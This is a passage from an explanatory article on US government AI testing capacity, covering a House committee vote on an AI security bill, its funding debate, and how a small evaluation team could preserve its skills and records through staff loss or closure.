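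The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June. It added work to the bill, including standards for AI agents and assessments of AI systems that do AI research by themselves. The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million and removing the limit of 15 experts, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. According to FedScoop, a broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029.

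*AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an American Institute of Physics page that tracks the bill, lists the committee vote as the latest step. If the House and Senate do not both pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

A law can give an office a lasting mandate and make money easier to obtain, but it cannot make staff stay. The law that created the Office of Technology Assessment is still in force, but the office has no staff. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports another bill to revive it.

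A legal duty can still affect which work survives a staff shortage, as it did with the Economic Research Service's outlook reports. The House bill would require the testing center to carry out evaluations but sets no minimum number, so a short-staffed center could comply by running a few easy tests on models that anyone can download.

### Two weeks or several years

If the hypothetical team of six learned that it would close in two weeks, its members would have 60 working days between them. They should first save anything that would be impossible to recover later: passwords, exact software versions, full transcripts, and the list of people who have seen the secret questions. This might take the engineer and the coordinator two or three days.

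A newcomer should start a practice run on the second or third day, even if the files are still untidy. The newcomer could come from another part of the same agency, if they are allowed to see the material. Meanwhile, someone else can interview the specialist and the team leader, who have the highest position scores. The team should then use the second week to fill the gaps the newcomer has found. The team leader should also introduce a successor to the right people at each developer in a call, rather than leaving a list of names, so that the successor can hear how the two sides discuss an unresolved problem.

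Two weeks is too short to train anyone. AI testing may take less time to learn than nuclear engineering, since the field is young, but a newcomer would still need to work on several evaluations to see how different kinds of test go wrong.

A government with years to prepare can make sure at least two people have each critical skill. For the invented team, hiring a second specialist and a deputy leader would increase the staff by a third, which is hard to justify in a budget while nobody is leaving. Teaching the transcript reader to train models would be cheaper. Regular practice runs by the newest member would show whether the files and training were good enough. Because young staff can leave quickly, the team could also rescore everyone every few months instead of once a year.

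Training a colleague protects against one resignation but not against a closure, because the colleague leaves too. For a skill to survive a closure, at least one person learning it has to work somewhere else, for example in another agency or on exchange at UK AISI. If the US office is still not hiring, people on loan or visiting researchers may be the only newcomers its remaining experts can teach.
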